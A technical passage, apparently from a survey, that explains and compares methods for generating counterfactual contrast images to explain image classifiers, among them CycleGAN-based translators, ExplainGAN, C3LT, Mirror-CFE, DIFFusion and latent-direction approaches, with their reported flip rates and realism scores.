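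However, Barbalau and colleagues solved an easier problem than CDeepEx does. Their images show a typical example of what the classifier labels a surprised face, and aren't tied to any particular photograph. Their search could look for an image between a and b if the target were set to one half for each and zero for every other class, which would also steer it away from third classes. But to explain a given photograph, the search would also have to start from that photograph's code and penalize distance from it, and the figures in the table don't show how well it would work then.

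### Which limits later methods removed

Image size was the first limit to be overcome. CDeepEx used digits enlarged to 64 by 64 pixels, and Luss and colleagues used faces of 224 by 224. StyleGAN2 and then diffusion models made it possible to work with detailed photographs, including those in ImageNet.

StylEx's trained encoder and the inversion methods for diffusion models also improved inversion, but neither guarantees that an edited image will keep every detail.

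Searching separately for each image is slow, and the result depends on the starting point. Luss and colleagues, for example, ran up to 9,000 steps of descent for a single pertinent negative. Many later methods instead train a network once to learn the change. In *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (2022), a small network takes an image's latent code and the desired classifier output, and returns the code of the contrast image. This avoids a search that could get stuck at explanation time, but training the network is also an optimisation that can fail, and a failure there affects many images at once. Sharpshooter, a method from 2021, needs even less computation because it moves in a straight line between codes. According to *Counterfactual Explanation via Search in Gaussian Mixture Distributed Latent Space*, however, Sharpshooter doesn't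 guarantee that features unrelated to the label stay the same.

Latent-space search is still in use, and *Counterfactual Training* (2026) includes REVISE, which searches the latent space of a VAE, among the methods it runs. A short step in latent space can change many things in the image, which is one of two weaknesses that better generators alone did not fix. *Counterfactual Explanation for Regression via Disentanglement in Latent Space* (2023) raises this problem for latent searches in general. For a photo of a monarch butterfly, the nearest code that changes the classifier's answer may change the wing line, the background and the light together.

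The search can also fail because the generator was trained on images alone. Its latent space mostly captures whatever varies most among them, and may leave out a detail the classifier relies on. *Explaining in Style* argues that an ordinary StyleGAN2 will not necessarily reveal the attributes that matter to a classifier, because its training does not involve the classifier. The problem is worst where the decision depends on fine details, as in photographs of the retina. No search can find a code for a detail the generator cannot produce, so the paper's method, StylEx, includes the classifier in the generator's training.

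## Training a generator to carry images from one class to the other

A translator is a network trained once on many images of a and b to turn one class into the other, with the target classifier's output as part of the training signal. It then produces each contrast image in a single pass, instead of requiring a separate search for each image.

Khorram and Li (2022), in *Cycle-Consistent Counterfactuals by Latent Transformations*, timed both approaches on handwritten digits. Their translator took about 9 microseconds per digit, while the search from *Explanations based on the Missing* took 68 seconds. The comparison favors the translator because it processed 256 digits at once and the timing excludes its training. Even so, a translator lets someone look through hundreds of contrast images in one sitting.

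### What a plain translator explains

Most of these methods borrow from CycleGAN, a 2017 network for turning one kind of picture into another, such as summer landscapes into winter ones, without matched pairs of photographs. One generator, G, turns images of a into images of b, and a second, F, does the reverse. Each is trained against a discriminator that learns to tell its output from real photographs of the destination class.

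The discriminators alone would allow G to turn every monarch into the same convincing viceroy. CycleGAN prevents this with a cycle-consistency loss, which compares each photograph with the result of a round trip:

$$L_{\text{cyc}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in a}\,\|F(G(x))-x\|_1+\mathbb{E}_{y\in b}\,\|G(F(y))-y\|_1$$

F can restore the original pose and light only if G's output still contains information about them.

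CycleGAN is trained on photographs sorted by label, without the target classifier, so it would produce the same viceroy for a classifier that relies on the wing as for one that relies on the willow leaves. *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber et al., 2022) points out that CycleGAN's images would reliably change a classifier's answer only if the classifier were always right. Even then, the images could show features that the classifier doesn't use, because a class often has more distinguishing features than a classifier needs.

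Mertes and colleagues tried CycleGAN on a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays with 91.7% accuracy. The classifier assigned only 37.75% of CycleGAN's contrast images to the contrast class, a share called the flip rate. The classifier makes too few mistakes on real X-rays to explain such a low rate, so CycleGAN's images must have lacked something that it relies on in real ones.

They then added a classifier-consistency term to the training loss:

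$$L_{\text{counter}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in a}\,\|C(G(x))-(0,1)\|_2^2+\mathbb{E}_{y\in b}\,\|C(F(y))-(1,0)\|_2^2$$

C is the classifier's pair of probabilities for a and b, so the loss is lowest when the classifier is certain of the other class. The flip rate rose to 94.68% (99.77% for healthy lungs and 87.19% for lungs with pneumonia). Mertes and colleagues aimed for certainty because they wanted changes that a layperson could see, and they note that a target such as (0.49, 0.51) would keep the image closer to the decision boundary.

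The problem hardly shows on easy data. Khorram and Li found that a plain CycleGAN changed the classifier's decision for 98.8% of handwritten digits, because a classifier with 99.4% accuracy correctly labels almost any well-drawn digit. To show how their own translator differs from CycleGAN, they trained a classifier without any 9s, much as Feghahati and colleagues had done with 8s. When they used their translator to turn 4s into 9s for this classifier, the results were unrecognisable, while its 1s looked normal. CycleGAN would have drawn ordinary 9s, which would not have revealed that the classifier was trained without them.

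A classifier term in the loss doesn't fully solve the problem, because the discriminator still pushes the generator to add typical features of b that don't affect the classifier's output. A high flip rate therefore means that the changes together are enough to flip the classification, but some of them may have no effect on it.

### ExplainGAN adds a mask

*ExplainGAN* (Samangouei, Saeedi and colleagues, 2018) builds a translator for two-class classifiers. It sorts the training images by the classifier's predictions rather than their true labels, so each discriminator learns the appearance of images that the classifier assigns to one class.

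An encoder turns the input x into a code, and a decoder produces three images from it: a reconstruction of x, a transformed version t that belongs to the other class, and a mask m with values between 0 and 1. The mask then combines the input with the transformed version:

$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot t$$

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Where the mask is 0, the original pixels stay unchanged, so encoding can't remove the dots on the monarch's head unless the mask covers them.

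The training loss has seven terms:

| Loss term | What it penalises | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Images that a discriminator can tell from real ones | An adversarial change flips the classifier |
| Classifier | Combined images that the classifier doesn't assign to the other class | The images explain the data, as CycleGAN's do |
| Reconstruction | Differences between x and its reconstruction | The code loses the pose or anatomy of the input |
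| Consistency | Differences between t and x outside the mask | The mask misses some of what changed in t |
| Count | Masks larger than a chosen share of the image | The mask spreads over the whole image |
| Smoothness | Edges within the mask | The mask breaks up into scattered pixels |
| Entropy | Mask values that are neither 0 nor 1 | The result is a faint blend of two images |

The last column is mostly inferred from the design, because Samangouei and colleagues tested removing the reconstruction loss and the mask but not each of the other terms. For each version, they trained a new classifier on the transformed images and measured its accuracy on real ones. On heart ultrasound images, accuracy was 97.3% with the full method, 96.1% without the reconstruction loss and 95.1% without the mask. A classifier trained on CycleGAN's images reached 84.1%, and one trained on real images reached 99.7%.

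These differences are weak evidence about the quality of the explanations. The combined images, which keep the original pixels, scored 91.4%, below the version with no mask. Any image with the typical features of its class would also do well on the test, whether or not the target classifier uses those features, so a good enough CycleGAN would pass too.

The pictures are more informative. When the method added or removed glasses on celebrity portraits, the mask closely followed the glasses and in one case left out the hair that hung over them. For the ultrasound images, the classifier had to tell a view of two heart chambers from a view of all four. The translator mainly changed the right ventricle and the outline of the sac around the heart. It changed the right atrium little, although that chamber also appears only in the four-chamber view. The classifier may not use the right atrium, but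 the penalty on mask size also discourages any change that isn't needed to flip the classifier's decision.

Khorram and Li found no public code for ExplainGAN, so they wrote their own and obtained a flip rate of 99.7% on digits. They also saw diffuse, unnatural changes, and some adversarial changes where the mask had failed.

### Progressive exaggeration produces a graded series

A single contrast image shows the end of a change but not how the classifier's score moved along the way. Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, let the user choose the score. Their network takes an image x and a shift δ, and returns an image $x_\delta$ for which

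$$f(x_\delta)\approx f(x)+\delta,$$

where f(x) is the probability that a two-class classifier gives to one of its classes. Repeating this for several values of δ gives a series in which, for example, a face gradually begins to smile.

The method divides the classifier's score range, from 0 to 1, into equal bins, and the generator receives the encoded image and the number of the desired bin. The discriminator is trained on real images, each labelled with the bin that contains its classifier score. It therefore learns what images with a score of about 0.7 look like, and penalises a generated image that looks real but belongs in a different bin from the one requested. It also treats the bins as an ordered scale, so that a score of 0.8 counts as closer to 0.7 than to 0.1.

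Three more losses complete the training:

- A Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, compares the desired score with the classifier's actual score for $x_\delta$. Without it, only the discriminator would judge whether an image belongs in its bin, and the classifier might disagree.
- A reconstruction loss requires δ = 0 to return the input. Without it, a request for no change could return a different face.
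- A cycle-consistency loss requires the network to recover x when it moves $x_\delta$ back to the original bin. Without it, the series could lose the person's identity along the way.

The network matched the requested scores almost perfectly for young and old faces, and less closely for smiles and for enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. A face-recognition network recognized 85.3% of faces as the same person when the smile changed and 72.2% when the age changed. It recognized the person in none of the images from xGEMs, the VAE search by Joshi and colleagues, because they were too blurry.

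Singla and colleagues also trained a smile classifier on data in which every smiling face belonged to a man, so that it could use gender as a shortcut. Apparent gender changed in 12% of faces when the generator added a smile and in 35% when it removed one. For a classifier trained on balanced data, the figures were 7% and 8%.

#### Chest X-rays and lost pacemakers

GANs tend to drop small details from X-rays. The first version of the method preserved the shape and size of the lungs but often lost the collarbones. *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly* (Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2021) attributes such losses to the encoder, which can ignore small or uncommon features. If the contrast image is missing a patient's pacemaker, a doctor may think it shows another patient.

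An ordinary reconstruction loss averages the error over all pixels, and a pacemaker covers few of them. The X-ray version instead computes the error for each anatomical region and divides it by the region's size, so that small regions count as much as large ones. It also compares a foreign-object detector's output on the original and the reconstruction. With this loss, the share of pacemakers the detector found in the contrast images rose from 40% to 52%, and the share of other hardware rose from 32% to 63%. The detector still missed nearly half of the pacemakers, partly because its own accuracy is about 80%.

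The same paper compares the method with CycleGAN. The table gives the flip rate and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and is lower when the generated images are more realistic. The FID values are for images that the classifier scored as diseased.

| Condition | Flip rate, CycleGAN | Flip rate, progressive exaggeration | FID, CycleGAN | FID, progressive exaggeration |
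|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 43% | 91% | 56 | 137 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 49% | 97% | 35 | 122 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 57% | 98% | 77 | 102 |

CycleGAN produced the more realistic X-rays, but about half of them did not change the classifier's decision. Choosing between the methods by realism alone would favour CycleGAN, even though it does not use the classifier.

In one series, the width of the heart grew from 20% to 34% of the width of the chest as the classifier's probability of an enlarged heart rose from 0.04 to 0.98. Even the largest heart was still below the 50% threshold doctors use. The automatic measurements may be too low, since 20% is implausibly small for a healthy heart, but the classifier may also have responded to something other than width.

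### C3LT learns a path between latent codes

ExplainGAN and progressive exaggeration both train an image generator from scratch, which is difficult for varied photographs. Khorram and Li's method, C3LT, keeps an existing generator fixed and trains two small networks that work only on its latent codes. One network, g, turns the code of a class a image into the code of a class b image, and the other, h, does the reverse. For images of digits and clothes, each network has two layers.

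Training combines four losses. The classification loss is $-\log p(b)$ for the contrast image. The proximity loss penalises pixel differences from the input and favours changes that are few and close together. The cycle-consistency loss applies g and then h to the input, and compares the result with the original in latent code, pixels and the features of a classifier. The adversarial loss uses a discriminator to keep the images realistic, because a generator can produce odd images from unusual codes.

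Khorram and Li added these losses one at a time on handwritten digits:

| Losses in use | Flip rate | Average pixel change | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 100% | 0.113 | 40.8 |
| With proximity added | 99.8% | 0.076 | 33.4 |
| With cycle consistency added | 99.8% | 0.069 | 30.0 |
| With the adversarial loss added | 99.9% | 0.072 | 22.8 |

The classification loss alone is enough to flip the class of every digit, but it allows g to return any 9 for a given 4, so the slant and stroke width may change as well. The proximity loss prevents most of these extra changes. Cycle consistency, which gives the method its name, brings a smaller improvement.

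Another of their measures compares how well two networks, one trained on images of a and one on images of b, can reconstruct the contrast image. By this measure, training with the classification loss alone produced images as typical of b as real ones, while the full method produced less typical images. This is expected because an image that stays close to a particular 4 can't also be the most typical 9.

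Since the generator is interchangeable, Khorram and Li could use BigGAN, which draws ImageNet classes at 256 by 256 pixels. Turning a rooster into a hen gave it a smaller comb, shorter legs and a larger belly, with the background mostly unchanged. But these inputs were BigGAN's own samples, so their latent codes were already known. A real photograph's code would first have to be found, which requires another search unless there is a trained encoder. Like the latent-space searches, C3LT also relies on a fixed generator, which may be unable to draw the detail that matters. StylEx, from *Explaining in Style*, addresses this by giving the generator the classifier's output during training.

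### One mapping for every pair of classes

A translator between a and b doesn't work for a and c, so each ordered pair of classes needs its own mapping. A classifier with n classes needs n(n − 1) mappings, which is 200 × 199 = 39,800 for 200 bird species and 999,000 for the thousand ImageNet classes. C3LT trains both directions together, which halves the number of training runs to 19,900 for the birds. At ten minutes each, those runs would take 138 days on one machine. Mertes and colleagues also suggest handling many classes as separate pairs.

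Few people will ask why a hummingbird was not classified as an albatross, so mappings are needed mainly between species that look alike. If each species has five look-alikes, 1,000 mappings would be enough. But each mapping also needs enough images of its two classes. Khorram and Li had about 6,000 training images per class, far more than most collections have for a single bird species.

Progressive exaggeration needs fewer networks, because it trains one for each class whose score it raises or lowers. The X-ray version used three for three conditions. For the birds that would mean 200 networks, each able to start from any species. However, a classifier with 200 classes gives most photographs a score near 0 for any given species, so few real images would fall in the middle bins.

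The other way to save work is to train one network that takes the classes to translate between as input. *Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) gives a GAN the image, its predicted class and the target class, and uses cycle consistency to limit the change to what the target requires. *CounterFlow* (2026) uses flow matching, in which a network learns the direction and speed at which to move an image towards another class. During training, it picks two classes at random and matches images of one with similar images of the other, measuring similarity by distance in the latent space of a VAE. Without this matching, the network could learn to move a monarch towards a viceroy in a different pose.

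A single network avoids thousands of training runs, but it still has to learn every pair of classes. If training draws ordered pairs of bird species at random, each pair comes up about once in 40,000 draws.

*Cycle Diffusion Model for Counterfactual Image Generation* (2025) applies cycle consistency to a diffusion model for brain images. The model's training loss has no classifier term, so like CycleGAN it shows how the groups in the data differ.

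### Mirror-CFE starts from the classifier's own features

In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) object that the latent space of a separate generator has no fixed relation to the classifier's decision boundary. Their method, Mirror-CFE, works with the features the classifier computes just before its last layer. Because the last layer is linear, one can calculate exactly where the boundary between a and b lies.

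Let v be the feature vector of the image and let $d=s_a-s_b$ be its logit difference. In feature space d is a linear function, $d=w\cdot v+c$, where w is the difference between the last layer's weights for a and for b, and c is the difference between their biases. Mirror-CFE moves the features straight towards the boundary:

$$v_k=v-2k\,\frac{d}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

The formula printed in the paper omits one division by the length of w, which changes the result unless that length is one. Substituting $v_k$ into the expression for d gives a new logit difference of $(1-2k)\,d$. At k = 0.5 the two classes tie, and at k = 1 the features reach their mirror image, where the difference has the same size but the opposite sign. For the picture of a cello, with a difference of about 3.7 in favour of "cello" over "violin", k = 0.6 gives −0.74, which makes "violin" about twice as likely as "cello".

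With more than two classes, moving along w also changes the logits of classes other than a and b. In that case, Mirror-CFE searches for features that swap the logits of a and b and leave the other logits unchanged. Since a originally had the highest logit, b has the highest at the mirror image. Halfway to the mirror image, a and b tie at the average of their two original logits, and a third class can still have a higher one.

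A decoder then turns the features into an image. The last features contain too little fine detail for sharp pictures, so the decoder also receives features from earlier layers. These are edited to fit $v_k$, but only within the regions that a heat map marks as important for a or b. On portraits in which the mouth had to open or close, the full method had a flip rate of 94%. Without the editing, the rate fell to 3%, because the earlier features reproduced the original face.

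Chowdhury and colleagues dropped the usual proximity loss after finding that it led the decoder to flip the classifier's decision with invisible noise. They replaced it with a triangulation loss, which requires distances between images to be roughly proportional to distances between their features. But removing the triangulation loss made little difference to most measurements on pictures of clothes.

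#### How the translators compare

Chowdhury and colleagues compared Mirror-CFE with ExplainGAN, C3LT and REVISE, the VAE search. (Their reference list names the wrong authors for ExplainGAN, but their description of a generator that fills a masked region matches it.) They also blurred each contrast image and classified it again, because blurring removes the fine noise found in many adversarial changes.

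| Method | Digits: flip rate | Digits: after blur | Digits: pixel change | Clothes: flip rate | Clothes: after blur | Clothes: pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 2% | 15% | 0.08 | 19% | 8% | 0.14 |
| ExplainGAN | 100% | 61% | 0.25 | 99% | 82% | 0.33 |
| C3LT | 100% | 79% | 0.17 | 100% | 87% | 0.32 |
| Mirror-CFE, first flip | 100% | 99% | 0.16 | 99% | 99% | 0.12 |
| Mirror-CFE, mirror image | 100% | 99% | 0.26 | 99% | 96% | 0.25 |

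The earlier translators flipped almost every image but changed far more of it than REVISE, which rarely succeeded. Blurring also undid many of their flips, lowering the flip rate on digits by 39 percentage points for ExplainGAN and 21 for C3LT. The size of the change doesn't explain this, since C3LT and the first flip of Mirror-CFE altered the digits by nearly the same amount. On the portraits, C3LT flipped every image, but only 81% stayed flipped after blurring, and it did not always preserve the person's identity.

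A flip can survive blurring even when the image hasn't changed meaningfully. For REVISE on digits, the flip rate rose from 2% to 15% after blurring, so blurring can itself push an image into the contrast class. For both clothes and blood cells, 99% of first-flip images passed the test, yet Chowdhury and colleagues describe most of the first-flip examples they show for clothes, and the one for blood cells, as adversarial. In these examples, clearly visible changes appeared only as k approached 1, well past the point where the classifier changed its answer.

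## Capturing the difference between two classes as a direction

A translator is a whole network, and training one usually takes thousands of images. A single vector can sometimes do the same job. If the latent codes of monarchs lie mostly in one region and those of viceroys in another, a vector d that leads from the monarchs to the viceroys can stand for the difference between the two classes. Such a vector is a class-difference direction. To make a contrast image, one inverts the photograph to its code z, adds a multiple of d and runs the generator:

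$$x'=g(z+\alpha d)$$

The number α sets the size of the change. One can raise it in small steps until the target classifier's prediction switches from a to b. Since d is the same for every photograph, one can also apply it to a hundred photographs of butterflies and note what changes in all of them.

Researchers obtain the direction d in several ways. Some of the resulting vectors describe how photographs of a and b differ, while others describe what the classifier responds to.

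### Subtracting one average from the other

DIFFusion, the method that Chiquier and colleagues built to teach people subtle differences, uses plain subtraction. It works with CLIP, a network that learned to match photographs with their captions and that turns an image x into a list of numbers E(x), its embedding. After scaling every embedding to length one, DIFFusion averages the embeddings of each class and subtracts:

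$$\Delta c=\operatorname{mean}_{x\in b}E(x)-\operatorname{mean}_{x\in a}E(x)$$

It then shifts the embedding c of the photograph in question:

$$\hat c=c+\omega\,\Delta c$$

Setting ω = 1 would move an embedding at the average of class a to the average of class b. Chiquier and colleagues used ω = 1 for cats and dogs and ω = 2 for their five other pairs of classes.

The generator is a diffusion model that draws images from CLIP embeddings. Inversion has already recorded the noise $z_t$ that each denoising step must add to reproduce the photograph. DIFFusion runs the steps again with the same noise and the new embedding, but leaves out the first $T_{\text{skip}}$ of them:

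$$\hat x_{t-1}=\mu(\hat x_t,\hat c)+\sigma_t z_t,\qquad t=T-T_{\text{skip}},\dots,1$$

Here μ is the model's estimate of a slightly cleaner image, and $\sigma_t$ scales the noise. The early steps mostly determine a picture's layout, and the late steps mostly determine its details. Skipping more steps therefore keeps the butterfly's pose and outline but allows less change. For each photograph, Chiquier and colleagues made ten versions, starting with the one that skipped the most steps, and kept the first one that changed class.

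These experiments had no target classifier. They used an ensemble of three networks, trained on the true labels, both to choose among the ten versions and to count the flips. The table compares DIFFusion with two ways of steering a diffusion model by text, one using the class names and the other using new words learned from images of each class. Distance is LPIPS, which compares two images' features in a neural network and is lower when the images look more alike.

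| Classes | DIFFusion: flipped | Distance | Class names: flipped | Distance | Learned words: flipped | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and cats | 100% | 0.245 | 100% | 0.187 | 100% | 0.211 |
| Smiling and not smiling | 100% | 0.116 | 100% | 0.104 | 100% | 0.181 |
| Spiky and rounded shapes | 98% | 0.176 | 68% | 0.343 | 97% | 0.332 |
| Retinas with and without drusen | 98% | 0.217 | 39% | 0.272 | 89% | 0.330 |
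| Two kinds of simulated black hole | 100% | 0.076 | 73% | 0.117 | 50% | 0.045 |
| Monarchs and viceroys | 100% | 0.218 | 86% | 0.328 | 100% | 0.289 |

For cats, dogs and smiles, the class names worked just as often and kept the image closer to the original. DIFFusion does better where words describe the difference poorly. The learned words also flipped every butterfly, but in the published example only DIFFusion produced the line across the wing. A flip in this test is therefore weak evidence that an image shows the right difference.

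The black hole images are a better test of discovery because Chiquier and colleagues did not know beforehand how the two classes differed. The images come from simulations of gas around a black hole with either a strong, "arrested" magnetic field or a weaker one. DIFFusion's images showed a more prominent ring of light in the arrested case and more uniform wisps in the other. People who studied transitions between the two classes also became better at telling them apart.

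A good direction still needs a generator that can draw the result. When Chiquier and colleagues skipped fine-tuning the diffusion model on each dataset but kept CLIP and the averages the same, the share of butterflies that flipped fell from 100% to 31%, and the share of retinas fell from 98% to about 52%.

#### How many images the averages need

With one photograph per class, Δc includes accidental differences between the two photographs, such as the butterflies' poses, the light and the leaves under them. Averaging n photographs per class shrinks these differences by a factor of √n, or about seven for 50 photographs. Chiquier and colleagues tried up to 500 images per class and found that, for most datasets, the contrast images stopped getting closer to the originals at around 50. Khorram and Li used far more, about 6,000 per class, to train their translator, although fine-tuning the diffusion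 model may require more images than computing the averages does.

More photographs don't remove a systematic difference. Squirreltail is a grass that grows in dry places, while Canada wild rye grows in more humid ones. When Chiquier and colleagues moved photographs of squirreltail towards Canada wild rye, the background changed more than the plant. The same method turned dachshunds into corgis mainly by changing the dog, even though the dataset also paired the breeds with different landscapes. The researchers attribute this to the dogs differing more from each other and standing out more clearly from the background. Both observations rest on example pictures, so they don't show how often each outcome occurs.

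Chiquier and colleagues regard this as both a limitation and a way to see bias in a dataset. It does not show whether a classifier trained on the grasses relies on the background when it chooses class a over class b.

### Average difference and classifier weights

A small example shows why we can't settle this from the averages. Suppose a latent code has two features, hair colour and a gender cue, and class a is "dark-haired" and class b is "blond". Class a's codes average (0, 0) and class b's average (2, 1). Within each class, both features have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.5, so people with lighter hair tend to score higher on the gender cue.

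The mean difference is d = (2, 1). If both classes are equally common and normally distributed, the best linear classifier has the weights

$$w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_b-\mu_a)=\frac{1}{0.75}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5\\-0.5&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

and the offset $-\tfrac12\,w\cdot(\mu_a+\mu_b)=-2$. Its score for b over a is 2 × hair − 2, and the gender cue plays no part in it. The reason is that people with hair value h have an average gender cue of 0.5h in both classes. Once the hair is known, the gender cue adds no information about the class.

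Starting from (0, 0), both directions reach the boundary halfway along their length:

| Direction | Point on the boundary | Change in hair | Change in gender cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference (2, 1) | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Classifier weights (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

The mean difference also changes the gender cue, although that change has no effect on the classifier's output. A viewer comparing the two portraits would see a more feminine face with lighter hair, and might wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on both.

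The point (1, 0.5) makes a more typical portrait than (1, 0). The average gender cue at a hair value of 1 is 0.5, so (1, 0) is a slightly unusual combination. But in this example, (1, 0.5) is the less accurate explanation.

Classifier weights can also mislead. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) uses the mean difference rather than the weights to represent a visual concept, and *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) follows it, on the grounds that weights chosen to separate two classes also pick up noise and unrelated features. In the example, if b instead averages (2, 0), the classes no longer differ in the gender cue, but the weights that best separate them become about (2.67, −1.33). Part of the variation in hair is correlated with the gender cue, so subtracting the cue cancels some of that variation. Moving along these weights would make the hair lighter and the face more masculine.

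Including the gender cue in the direction is correct if the goal is to explain the classifier, because its score for "blond" falls when the gender cue rises, but it is a mistake if the goal is to describe how blond people differ from dark-haired ones.

A direction computed from true labels describes the data, so it stays the same whichever classifier is being explained. A direction that describes the classifier has to come from the classifier's predictions or its weights. But sorting the photographs by prediction and averaging each group still leaves the gender cue in the direction. In the original example, the images that the classifier calls blond have a hair value above 1. At every hair value, the gender cue averages half that value, so the averages of the two predicted groups again differ in the direction (2, 1). Removing the gender cue requires the weights, or an experiment that changes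 hair and gender separately.

### Fitting a linear classifier in the latent space

The target classifier is usually a deep network that has no weights for latent codes, so one trains a linear classifier on the codes instead. Its weight vector w is perpendicular to its boundary. *Latent Diffusion Autoencoders* (2025) derives this from the equal scores of any two points $y_1$ and $y_2$ on the boundary, which make $w\cdot(y_2-y_1)$ zero. Moving along w is therefore the shortest way across the boundary. In that paper, the classes are brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease and of healthy people, and adding a multiple of w to a scan's code adds features of the disease.

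Much of this work uses the generator from *Diffusion Autoencoders* (2021), which pairs a diffusion model with an encoder that compresses the image to a short code, typically 512 numbers. The code holds the content of the picture, and a noise map the size of the image holds details such as the arrangement of individual hairs. *Diffusion Autoencoders* trained linear classifiers on the codes of labelled portraits, then moved the codes of real photographs along the classifier weights for attributes such as smiling. The edited images kept each person's hair and background.

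Those labels came from people, so the weights describe smiles and not any particular smile classifier. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) instead trains the linear classifier to imitate the target classifier. It then computes how far to move along any chosen direction v to reverse the score exactly:

$$\delta=-2\,\frac{w\cdot z}{w\cdot v}\,v$$

For the hair example, the offset of −2 has to be added to w·z. Starting from (0, 0), the formula leads to (2, 0) along the weights and to (2, 1) along the mean difference. Along the gender cue alone, v = (0, 1), the denominator is zero, so no change in that cue would flip the answer. A denominator close to zero requires a huge step, probably to a code that the generator can't turn into a sensible image. The formula also guarantees a flip only for the imitation, so one still has to run the target classifier on the result.

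In practice, the weights often mix features that were separate in the small example. *Hierarchical Diffusion Autoencoders and Disentangled Image Manipulation* (2023) reports that making a face older tends to add glasses, and arching the eyebrows tends to make it more feminine. One likely cause is that a single number in a real code can affect several visible features. In the paper, a few weights were large and most were small, and setting the small ones to zero reduced the side effects.

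#### Several directions for one class

A single direction also fails when the contrast class contains different kinds of image. Suppose half the viceroys in a collection have open wings and half have closed wings. The average viceroy lies between the two, and moving towards it may produce a butterfly with half-open wings or a blur.

*DifCluE* (Jain, Sangroya and Vig, 2025) addresses this by encoding the images with a diffusion autoencoder and grouping the codes with k-means, which assigns each code to the cluster with the nearest average. It then trains a linear classifier to recognise the clusters. Each cluster $j$ has its own weight vector $w_j$, and adding a multiple of $w_j$ to the code of an image from outside the class gives the code of that cluster's contrast image.

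To test whether the clusters were meaningful, Jain and colleagues merged two attributes, such as blond hair and bangs, into one class without giving the method labels for which image had which. They then made two contrast images for each portrait that had neither attribute. If the method had recovered the hidden division, one image would show blond hair and the other bangs. Across four such pairs of attributes, a separate attribute classifier found the expected one in 83% of the images, compared with 53% for DISSECT, an earlier method that must retrain its generator to change the number of explanations. The two methods were close on most other measures, including realism.

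The experiment made the task easier by setting the number of clusters to two, the correct number. For melanomas, the paper's opening example, nobody knows how many kinds there are. Because the classes come from labels, the directions show the kinds of image in the data, and a classifier may respond to only some of them.

#### Directions inside the target classifier

Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, fit the linear classifier to the target classifier's hidden activations. For each class, they take up to 60 images that the target classifier assigns to it, regardless of true label, and record the activations of a hidden layer, which form a grid with one vector for each part of the image. They keep only the vectors that contributed strongly to the prediction and train the linear classifier to separate class a's vectors from class b's.

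To check the direction, they took images that the network assigned to one class and shifted their activations towards another, using the best of ten distances. For a network trained to resist adversarial changes, the average probability of the new class rose from 0.001 to 0.637, and the new class became the top prediction in about 80% of the pairs. For an ordinary network of the same design, the average reached only 0.335, and the top prediction switched to the new class in about 34% of the pairs. Most of these pairs were random, so they rarely involved classes that anyone would confuse.

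A direction in a hidden layer can't be viewed directly, so Herdt and Otero Baguer show patches of real photographs whose activations lie far along it. When they explained "Siberian husky" and "Alaskan malamute" separately, both explanations showed similar noses, eyes and ears. When they explained the difference between the two classes, patches of grass and the tops of human heads appeared as evidence for "malamute".

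They tested the human heads by pasting a person into the corner of 60 images that the network had labelled husky:

| Image | Average probability of "husky" | Average probability of "malamute" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.377 | 0.203 |
| With the person added | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| With a black patch of the same shape | 0.342 | 0.189 |

Adding the person removed the network's preference for "husky", while adding the black patch barely changed it, so covering part of the picture can't explain the result. However, every image used the same cutout of a person, taken from a photograph that the network had labelled malamute, so something else about that cutout may have contributed.

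In an appendix, they use a GAN to generate images of what a tumour classifier responds to on tissue slides. The generated images showed the edges of islands of tumour cells in particular orientations, whereas real patches had suggested only that the classifier responded to the islands.

### Querying the target classifier

If the target classifier runs on someone else's server, its hidden layers are inaccessible. In *Global Counterfactual Directions*, Sobieski and Biecek (2024) use a single photograph to find a direction from the classifier's outputs alone.

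They encode the photograph with a diffusion autoencoder, add many small random changes to the code and turn each altered code into an image. For each image they record the classifier's score and the LPIPS distance from the photograph. A small network, the proxy, learns to predict both numbers from the code. Unlike the classifier on the server, the proxy has gradients that anyone can compute. The gradient at the photograph's own code gives what they call the g-direction:

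$$d_g=\nabla_z\big(p_f(z)+\lambda\,p_s(z)\big)$$

Here $p_f$ predicts the score of the current class and $p_s$ predicts the distance. Moving against $d_g$ lowers the score while limiting the visible change. For any other photograph, the method tries several step sizes along the same direction and keeps the best.

In the hair example, this procedure would find the classifier's weights rather than the mean difference, because random changes to the code vary hair and gender independently and the classifier's score changes only with hair. This is close to the experiment Lipton had in mind, whereas class averages compare two groups that differ in many ways. The result still depends on the generator. If lighter hair always comes with a more feminine face in its latent space, random changes to the code cannot vary the two independently.

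A direction found from one portrait worked on nearly all the portraits tested. On high-resolution portraits, the flip rate was 97.5% for smiles and 96.0% for age. On chest X-rays, with one direction per condition, it ranged from 74.7% for lung lesions to 91.4% for lung opacity. Sobieski and Biecek repeated the search for an age direction from five portraits, and the flip rates stayed within about one percentage point of 96.4%.

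The five directions all altered the skin in some way, but they had different effects on the eyes and chin. The same direction could also affect people differently. One changed the skin and mouth of one woman but mainly the upper lip of two men, perhaps because moustaches are more common among older men. All of these changes flipped the classifier's decision, so no single direction is the only difference between young and old, and someone who saw the result of just one would get an incomplete account.

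Sobieski and Biecek use the proxy's second derivatives to compute further directions, called h-directions, which are at right angles to one another and along which the combined score changes most sharply. For smiles, the best three had flip rates of 91.4%, 78.1% and 72.7%, and each changed the cheeks and mouth differently.

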